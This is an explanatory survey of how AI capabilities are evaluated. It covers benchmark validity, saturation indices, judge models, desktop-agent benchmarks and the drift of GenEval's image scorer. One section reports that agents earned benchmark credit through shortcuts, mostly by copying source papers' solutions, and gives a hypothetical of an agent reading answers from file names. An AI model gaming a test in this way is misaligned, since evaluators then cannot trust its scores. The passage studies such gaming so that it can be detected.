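# Evaluating new AI capabilities: image and media generation, computer use and scientific reasoning

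## What an AI evaluation consists of and why new abilities break it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Someone gives the system a set of tasks, records its responses, and scores the results. People typically run evaluations to compare models or to find out whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation, with the same tasks and scoring rule for every system. The best-known benchmarks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, consist of written questions with short written answers. AI systems now also make pictures and video, operate computers through the screen, and carry out scientific research, but these benchmarks measure little of those abilities.

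Evaluation practice is still unsettled, even for quiz-style tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, issued its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers automatically scored tests of language models but leaves out tests of agents (systems that use tools over many steps to reach a goal) and tests that need an expert's judgment, so it offers the least guidance on the newest abilities.

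### One question, five parts

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the output of a pipeline in which people construct tasks, record what the system does, score it and report the result. Adding the environment in which the system works gives five parts, and even a single science question involves all of them. For example, an invented question, easier than those in real benchmarks, might ask what share of receptors holds a drug molecule when the drug binds the receptor with a dissociation constant of 10 nanomolar and its free concentration is 30 nanomolar. The options are (A) 25%, (B) 33%, (C) 75% and (D) 90%.

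The task is the question, the options, an instruction to the model, and an answer key containing the letter C. Even the instruction varies between evaluators. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compares four software packages that pose the questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each package words the instruction differently, and their default temperatures, which control how random the model's replies are, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different wordings and temperatures on one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. This difference was not statistically significant, because with only 198 questions a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points.

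A quiz has almost no environment, since text goes in and text comes out. The model still has to run on somebody's computers, though, and Epoch AI found that the choice of hosting company affected scores for openly available models more than anything else. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this comparison. Agents' scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's result on a programming benchmark by up to 11%.

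The record for the drug question is a paragraph of reasoning and a final line. For an agent, the record is a trajectory, which includes everything the agent saw and did, and what resulted. Scoring the quiz takes a few lines of code that search the reply for a phrase such as "answer is (C)" and compare the letter with the key. This method is simple and its scores are hard to dispute, but a model that correctly worked out 75% and ended with "so, the third option" would get no credit. Scoring a success as a failure is called a false negative, and the opposite error is a false positive.

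The reported result is usually one number, the share of questions answered correctly. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that this average treats every question as equally informative about ability. Item response theory, a statistical method common in school testing, instead estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates. Under this method, two models with the same percentage can have different estimated abilities.

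### What the number is supposed to mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A correct answer to the drug question might come from reasoning about chemical equilibrium, recalling a memorised formula, or discarding implausible options. Jo and Wilson therefore call a benchmark score an inference that depends on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. Most evaluators don't state that theory, so it is hard to tell what has improved when a score rises.

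Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or answers are in a system's training data or the system can look them up during the test. A model trained on the drug question and its answer, C, can answer correctly without using any chemistry. An agent with web access can find the answer during the test, which Dong and colleagues discuss as search-time contamination. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk, but outsiders then cannot inspect them.

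A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to know whether 10% is a poor result or a strong one, and the baseline can be well below 100%. *OS-Omni* (2026) cites a human success rate of 72.36% on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. An agent that scores 75% on OSWorld has done better than those people but still failed a quarter of the tasks.

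### When the output is a picture, a desktop job or a paper

Suppose the task is to draw five cars on a street. The instruction is still one line of text and the environment is still trivial, but no answer key can list every correct picture, so the scorer has to examine the image. GenEval, an older benchmark of this kind, uses an object detector, a program that finds and names things in pictures. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) warns that detector errors can penalise images that satisfy the prompt. *EPIC* (2026) describes a check that used the language model GPT-5.5 as a judge model, an AI model that scores the output of another. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's scorer had failed and judged that 190 of them met the requirements. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, and the check covered only failed images, so it doesn't show how many bad images passed.

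A long desktop job changes all five parts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, consists of 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and filling in an old web portal. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim requires. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a user simulated by a program. The environment, which is negligible for a quiz, takes serious work here. The builders host their own versions of 31 web services so that they can control the starting state and inspect the final one.

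The record of a run grows to hundreds of steps, and what the evaluator keeps can change the verdict. Dong and colleagues had two judge models re-examine 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. When they withheld the screenshots, one judge changed 12 verdicts and the other 13.

Checkers do much of the scoring. These are programs that inspect a final state, file or answer to decide whether the system succeeded. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. *OSWorld 2.0* applies about 27 such checkpoints per job and uses judge models for 11.53% of the total score, on questions such as whether an email suits its context.

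There is also no one obvious number to report. The best agent in the June 2026 results fully completed 20.6% of the jobs, but its partial score, the average share of each job's checkpoints that it met, was 54.8%. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so the score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. An agent that succeeds on a given task three times in four will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but Anthropic calculates that it will succeed all three times only 42% of the time. Which figure to report depends on whether the user can tolerate a failed attempt.

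When the task is to write a research paper, there is no answer key. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a scientific paper and a follow-up direction that, as far as its author knows, nobody has published. The agent must write a new paper and submit it with its code and logs. A judge model then scores the submission one item at a time against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. These criteria come from conditions set by the original paper's author, and they cover whether the work is honest, whether it is complete, and whether it achieves what the scientist asked for. The logs are part of the evidence, since the numbers in the paper have to match them. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met every condition.

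### The older recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic tests in which tasks are text only, the output is easy to grade, an expert needs several hours at most, and experts still outperform the model. These features made the tests easier to build and run. Text needs no elaborate environment, easily graded output needs no judge, and short tasks are cheap to run in large numbers. As long as experts were ahead, they could supply a reliable answer key and scores had room to rise. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete and uses GPQA to represent it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, lists top scores of around 95% and notes that the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

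Image generation tasks are no longer text only or easy to grade. Computer use tasks are no longer short, and they aren't text only when the agent works from screenshots, but they are still fairly easy to grade as long as success leaves a trace that a program can inspect. In scientific reasoning, written questions are still text only, short and easy to grade, but experts are losing their lead on them. Open research tasks are neither short nor easy to grade. The 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours each to produce. In such research, the scientist can say what a good result would have to show, but has no finished answer to compare it with.

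Epoch AI advises giving up at least one ingredient and accepting that the benchmark will take more time and money. Some of its examples give up only one. In one, its staff photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. This test is no longer text only, but it is quick and easy to grade, and the top models scored around 40%. The three new abilities are harder to evaluate because a realistic test of them tends to lose two or more ingredients at once. That gives benchmark builders a reason to favour tasks that are still easy to grade, such as desktop jobs with clear end states. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate scoring can favour abilities that machines can readily score over the ones evaluators care about.

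### Checking the scorer

When a detector or a judge model does the scoring, evaluators have to compare its scores with people's. People don't fully agree with each other either. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, individual annotators matched their colleagues' consensus 94.8% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect 100% from a program. Two measures of agreement are common.

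Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 images and give the same verdict on 94. If they had each passed 90% of images at random, they would agree on about 82. Their agreement is therefore 12 points above chance, out of a possible 18, and kappa is 0.67. The correction is often large in practice. For example, the two judge models that Dong and colleagues used agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, for a kappa of 0.71.

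AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits scorers that give a grade instead of a pass/fail verdict. It is the share of pairs of one good and one bad output in which the scorer grades the good one higher. Random grading scores 0.5 on average. If a scorer gives two good images 9 and 6 and two bad ones 7 and 2, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75.

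### Whether the score required the ability

A benchmark can mislead even when its tasks are sound and its scorer is accurate. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing condition protocol validity: a high score supports a claim about an ability only if that ability was necessary to get the score.

A benchmark might ask an agent to identify chemical compounds from their spectra, the patterns of light they absorb. Suppose the builders accidentally leave the compounds' names in the file names, such as "caffeine", and the agent reads the answers there. The agent has broken no rule and the answer key is correct, but a score of 95% is no evidence that the agent can read a spectrum. If the builders rename the files and the score drops to 40%, the other 55 points came from the file names. Shao and colleagues call this difference the "Mislead gap".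 Before they conclude that an agent's shortcut inflated a score, they want evidence that the benchmark exposed the shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. For example, a revealing file name does not affect the score if the agent never sees it.

The condition has to apply to the whole score rather than to single answers. A blind guess at the drug question has a one in four chance of being right, but guessing on 198 such questions yields about 50 correct answers, far below a high score.

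Violations can be common. Shao and colleagues examined 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of science problems from OpenAI, and judged that 331 had earned credit through a shortcut, mostly by finding the source paper and copying its solution. Their detector, itself a judge model, missed 9 of 38 copied solutions in a hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so the true share may well be higher. Removing web access would prevent this copying, but it would also spoil any test in which looking things up is part of the job. A stronger agent may also find a shortcut that weaker ones missed, so Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scorer change.

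## How fast benchmarks stop being informative

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and an accurate scorer can stop being useful as AI systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high and so close together that it no longer separates them. A buyer comparing two models learns little from a test on which both score 99%, and a researcher can't use it to tell whether next year's model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common saturation is among 60 language model benchmarks.

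### A saturation index for 60 text benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that large AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They also added some from highly cited papers and searched for more of the kinds that were scarce, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 include GPQA and a few tests of agents that work through text. The study excluded multimodal benchmarks, which involve images or other media, so it provides no evidence on image generation or on desktop tasks that agents perform from screenshots. The selection also favours benchmarks that developers reported often.

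The definition requires the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and to score close to the maximum that the benchmark seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable but score well below that maximum, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated.

Their index starts from the standard error of a score, which estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of similar questions. For a score s, written as a fraction, on a benchmark with n questions:

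SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / m ), where m = n^α

With α = 1, every question counts and this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, so m is the square root of n and 400 questions count as 20. They then compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE of the difference = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between first and fifth place divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The index S is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

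By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an S of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions, the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart, and S was 0.22.

The index captures only half of the definition, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, which puts the top model at the ceiling by construction. LiveBench, whose builders update its questions regularly, got an S of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. In their late-2025 data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which works out to an S of about 0.88 for 198 questions. The best scores have since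 reached about 95%. A high S therefore means that the leading models had similar scores at the time, but the benchmark may still have had room to record progress.

### What did and did not go with saturation

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be highly saturated, meaning they had lost most of their power to separate the top models. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks older than five years, but it was already 42.9% among those less than two years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. Age did, however, have one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included many properties together.

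Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This correlation follows partly from the formula, because if the scores stay the same and n grows, the standard error shrinks, R rises and S falls. More questions do allow finer comparisons, but the correlation shouldn't count as an independent discovery about what makes benchmarks last.

Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that keeping test questions private protects a benchmark from saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Their advice not to rely on secrecy alone is still sensible. The evidence on answer format is better. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between the 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and the 31 with open-ended answers, and the two groups were of similar age. Benchmarks written by experts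 seemed to saturate less than others of comparable age, though the groups in that comparison differed in age overall.

### How much the headline depends on one setting

The results depend heavily on the choice of α. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 0.90 and 0.86. The table gives S for this invented benchmark under three values of α. The last two columns, from the sensitivity analysis by Akhtar and colleagues, compare their results for the 60 real benchmarks at each α with those at the default α.

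| α | Questions that count, of 400 | R | S | Rank correlation with default | Real benchmarks in the same saturation band as under the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 14 of 60 |
| 0.5 (default) | 20 | 0.39 | 0.86 | – | – |
| 1 | 400 | 1.74 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 11 of 60 |

The same test, with the same five models, can look almost completely saturated or hardly saturated at all, depending on how saturation is calculated. Across the real benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated was fairly stable, but most benchmarks changed saturation bands, usually to a neighbouring one. Using the top three models instead of the top five also left the order mostly intact (a correlation of 0.92), and 48.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. It therefore seems safe to say that Math-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but much less safe to say that nearly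 half of benchmarks are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and counting every question would have made the largest ones look unsaturated almost automatically. But the default can make large tests look too saturated. With 10,000 questions, S can be 0.7 even when the gap between first and fifth place is six ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would call a clear difference. A low S doesn't guarantee a clear ranking either. In the example with all 400 questions counted, R is 1.74, below the 1.96 that a conventional test requires, so the fifth model might be as good as the first. Other researchers have already adopted the index with the same defaults. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, extends it to seven writing benchmarks.

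### How long individual benchmarks last

Unlike a snapshot of leaderboards, the histories of individual benchmarks can show how long each took to saturate. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of its benchmark builders, Greg Burnham puts the useful life of GPQA at about two years from its release in late 2023, and considers this a success. Tom Adamczewski describes a worse case with MirrorCode, a benchmark he was developing in which an AI system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before it came out.

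*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam and a rise in accuracy from roughly 12% to 66.3% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. It concludes that tests meant to be challenging for years are now "saturated in months". In cybersecurity, David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has some interest in saying that public tests are inadequate.

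### Why replacements come late

Benchmarks of hard tasks need people whose time is expensive. Estimates of what a large benchmark costs are mostly informal, such as a loose mention of millions of dollars on the Epoch AI podcast. Hours of human work are easier to document. For Humanity's First Exam, a 2026 benchmark of elementary questions, people gave 1,260 answers to the candidate questions at a median of 1.5 minutes each, or around 30 hours in all. RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR, needed 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The human baseline alone therefore took up to 568 hours.

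Money doesn't fully solve the problem, because few people can now write suitable tasks. When models could not yet answer graduate-level questions, any competent graduate student could write them. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems needs professional mathematicians, and Burnham says the bottleneck is thinking of problems. Each one must be unsolved and interesting, and a program must be able to check proposed solutions. Contributors can work in parallel, but Burnham reviews every problem himself, which also limits the pace. MirrorCode had one main engineer, and Adamczewski thinks three would have built it much faster. He guesses AI tools doubled his speed, but adds that people are bad at estimating such effects.

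Checking the tasks also takes time, but skipping it can leave invalid questions in the benchmark. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks at rates from 2% to 42%, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what checking removes. The team at Google began with 315 finished groups of related questions. They dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people solved the initial question. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults then removed another 115. This left 136 groups, less than half of the original set, even though the questions were elementary.

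Kelly and colleagues started writing questions in May 2026, finished the variants in late July and published in November. Six months is quick for a benchmark made this carefully, but 16 of the 18 models in their main results came out after they had finished collecting questions.

Benchmark builders also have to run models on the tasks to see which tasks are hard, and this has become expensive for agents. Hugging Face reports that one evaluation of nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000, and calculates that repeating each run eight times would bring it to about $320,000. Evaluators can often cut computing costs for older question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while preserving the ranking of models, but the best comparable saving for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5. These costs are a greater burden for universities and public bodies than for AI companies.

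This creates an incentive problem because the companies with the most money for hard benchmarks are often the ones whose models the benchmarks test. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of the mathematics questions. OpenAI owns these questions and can see them and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. The arrangement produced a benchmark that might not otherwise have existed, but gave OpenAI access that its competitors lacked. Academic habits can also add delay. Adamczewski observes that academic teams have tended to work privately for months until they have a polished paper, whereas software developers would release early and improve in public.

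Benchmark developers have some incentive to work faster. Adamczewski expects that if nearly every benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working alternative would have something very valuable and would attract funding. That seems plausible for tests of abilities that companies want to advertise, but it is less clear whether there is the same demand for tests that might reveal a danger or a weakness.

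### Two meanings of the evaluation gap

Official surveys describe the result as a gap, but they use the word in different senses. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes a widening gap between the speed of AI progress and people's ability to measure and manage it. This is a gap in timing, and building benchmarks faster would narrow it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "evaluation gap" to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". One reason it gives is contamination, which most developers neither track nor disclose. Another is that automated tests in controlled settings leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In one study it cites, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting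 and quality before a real project could use it.

A new, harder benchmark can separate models again without predicting real-world performance any better. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected AI systems that could answer half of GPQA's questions to change the economy far more than they did. Burnham replies that people expected too much of GPQA, which was only ever evidence about performance on similar questions. Both points seem right, and they suggest that anyone replacing a saturated benchmark should ask what the old one failed to predict before making a harder version.

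### Whether saturation means mastery

Saturation may also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark is valid and the top models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on its release day is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. On this view, builders should worry less about how long a benchmark lasts.

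An average score near 100% can hide failures that matter to users. Humanity's First Exam tests for such failures with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, wording or layout but keep the logic. Models answer without tools, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference.

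Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The main measure is a stricter one, an estimate of the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A small example shows why the drop is so steep. Suppose a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries on the fourth question, and only five of them avoid the mistake, so its score for the family is 33%.

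The stricter measure also separates models that the ordinary one cannot. The best and fifth-best single-try scores are 1.7 points apart, or about 1.5 standard errors if the published confidence intervals are treated as independent. For the consistency scores, the gap is 11.9 points, or about three standard errors. Evaluators may therefore be able to keep distinguishing between models on a benchmark that looks saturated by changing how they score it, without writing new questions.

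On average across the 18 models, roughly half of the missing points came from inconsistency, on questions that a model got right on only some of its six tries. The other half came from questions it failed every time. Among the leading models, most failing families had only one question that caused trouble, and different models often failed on the same one. By a judge model's estimate, about 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. So the models had mastered most of these tasks, but an average near 97% concealed specific gaps.

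These results don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one model in a calibration panel had failed it, and applied a similar rule to the variants. Ordinary questions would presumably produce fewer errors. With a strict measure, one wrong reference answer can also bring a whole family's score to zero. A second judge model flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible, so such mistakes probably had little effect here.

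The lack of a full human comparison is a more serious gap. People answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and nobody tried the variants. If human mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably much higher, because someone who understands a puzzle will usually solve it again, but nobody has measured it. Until someone does, we can conclude from the 86% figure that the models are not perfectly reliable, but we can't tell whether they are less reliable than people.

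Agents' scores can fall even further when evaluators require repeated success. On τ-bench, an older set of customer service tasks, Hugging Face cites a drop from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on eight. Kelly and colleagues left out image generation because they wanted text answers that a judge could grade objectively. They propose extending the method to image generation, which would show whether a model that draws five cars correctly once can do so every time.

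## Checking whether a generated image matches its prompt

Evaluators turn the prompt into conditions that every correct picture must meet, and a person or a program then checks the picture against each one. If the prompt asks for five cars on a street, the picture must show cars, there must be exactly five, and they must be on a street. Comparing the output with a reference image would fail most correct pictures, because the cars can be of any make and colour, seen from any angle, in any weather.

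Early automatic measures did not check whether an image met the conditions in its prompt. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2017, uses a neural network to convert large sets of generated and real images into lists of numbers, then measures how far apart the two sets' averages and spreads are. A small distance suggests that the generated images look realistic as a group, but Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeGenBench* that such distances ignore the prompt. Shuffling a model's images among the prompts would not change its FID. CLIPScore, from 2021, does use the prompt. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to summarize the image and the prompt as numbers, then measures how similar the two summaries are. This captures the general subject, but Liang and colleagues note that such measures are weak at judging spatial relations and which attribute belongs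 to which object. For example, if the prompt asks for a black dog and a brown cat, an image of a brown dog and a black cat can score about as well as a correct one.

### How GenEval scores a picture

GenEval, released in 2023, checks each condition in a prompt separately. Its 553 prompts are built from templates and test six skills: drawing one object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects each in a given colour. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scorer works.

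To check a picture generated from the prompt "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", a program first runs an object detector that searches for a bus and a microwave and outlines each one. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs in which people labelled everyday objects. If the detector doesn't find both objects, the picture fails. The program then cuts out the box around each object and blanks the background, and CLIP picks the colour name that fits best. For a prompt about position, such as "a toothbrush above a bus", the program compares the coordinates of the two boxes and limits how close they may be and how much they may overlap. For a prompt about number, it counts the detected objects.

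Each step in GenEval can go wrong. The program has trouble blanking the background of objects with holes, which can cause errors in the colour check. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. But when GenEval came out, its results matched human judgment on 83% of the images in its validation study, and on 91% of those where the human annotators all agreed. It became a standard test, and developers often used it to report gains of two or three points over earlier models.

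### The re-audit of December 2025

Kamath and colleagues checked whether those verdicts still matched people's judgments. They ran the 553 prompts through eight image models released between 2022 and 2025. For the six models whose training included rewritten prompts, they also generated images from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people judged each image, producing 23,226 annotations, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

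The table shows the results for the original prompts, in percent. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | GenEval's scorer | People | A scorer with constant 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65 |
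| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78 |

The automatic score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that a fixed automatic scorer disagrees more and more with human judgment as the systems it scores change.

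Their explanation is that newer models' pictures look less and less like the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel a bench, so the scorer reported no dining table. Bagel also drew a toothbrush above a bus, as asked, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or in people's hands, and things in the sky tend to be birds.

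These examples are convincing, but the gap can also grow when the detector gets no worse. Suppose a scorer fails 17% of correct images and passes 17% of wrong ones, whichever model made them. It would then have the 83% agreement that GenEval had at release. When about half of a model's images are correct, the two kinds of error roughly cancel. When 93% are correct, few wrong images remain to be passed by mistake, so almost all the errors lower the score. The last column of the table applies these error rates to the human scores and shows a predicted gap of almost 15 points for Gemini. Much of the measured drift could therefore come from models improving while the scorer's error rates stay the same.

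However, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because it would keep the models in the right order. GenEval's scorer rated Gemini 3.4 points below Bagel, while people rated it 5.4 points above. The errors must therefore depend on which model generated the image, as the detector explanation implies. This is a more serious problem for users than a constant error rate because it can make the worse model score higher.

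GenEval's scorer hid saturation on the rewritten prompts. People passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art. These scores are too close to tell the models apart with 553 prompts. GenEval's scorer gave the same four models scores between 79.6% and 87.2%, with the highest going to Qwen-Image, which had the lowest human score. The automatic results therefore suggested clear differences between the models and at least 12 points of room for improvement, when there was little of either. The saturation index from the previous section would have been wrong too, because it relies on the published scores being correct.

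### Still in use, and now a training target

Developers still report GenEval scores. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report from July, lists Google's Nano Banana Pro at 0.83, below the open models Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev, both at 0.87. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave Nano Banana Pro 8.65 and Qwen-Image 3.04. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But Qwen-Image is so far behind in the annotators' ratings that it seems unlikely to really be better at following GenEval's simple prompts.

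GenEval is now also used to train image models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many images, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. One such method, Flow-GRPO, used GenEval's detector as the reward and raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared this trained model with a simpler approach, in which the original model generates 16 images and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, chooses the best. The test used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, most of them harder than the originals. People who didn't know which model had made each image judged the results, as did a detector that followed GenEval's rules and a vision-language model.

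| Judge | Best of 16 images, original model | One image, trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

The two automatic judges erred in opposite directions. The detector recognised 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct images chosen from the original model. Most of this difference came from prompts about colour, where the detector used the same colour classifier as the training reward. The vision-language model recognised 95% of the correct images from both, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong images that the other vision-language model had chosen, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. Wrong images that pass such a selection tend to be wrong in ways that this kind of model misses. After correction for the study's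 many comparisons, only the vision-language judge's result differs significantly from the human result, but a second human check on new images found a similar gap of 6.5 points.

Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand or using a judge of a different kind from both the training reward and the model that picks the images. Checking random images isn't enough, because a judge can be accurate on those and still miss errors in the selected ones.

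### GenEval 2 and the scoring of atoms

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement, GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts, again made from templates. The prompts combine 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), six spatial relations, three verbs, and counts from two to seven. Half of the objects are not in COCO. Each object, attribute, count or relation is an "atom", and there are 100 prompts of each length from three to ten atoms. For example, "Two metal toys" has three atoms, and "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

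For half of the prompts, an annotator marked each atom that an image got right, and the image counted as correct only if it got every atom right. The best whole-prompt score was 35.8%, for Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, compared with more than 94% on GenEval.

The automatic scorer no longer uses a detector. It relies on a visual question answering (VQA) model, a vision-language model that answers questions about an image. There were already two popular ways to score images with such a model. TIFA, from 2023, has a language model turn the prompt into N questions with expected answers aᵢ. The score is the share of the VQA model's answers âᵢ that match:

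TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

VQAScore, from 2024, asks one question about the whole prompt and uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}?")

The new method, Soft-TIFA, combines the two. It asks one question per atom, as TIFA does, but uses probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so no atom is left out. If pᵢ is the probability that the VQA model gives to the correct answer for atom i, there are two ways to average:

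Soft-TIFA AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Soft-TIFA GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

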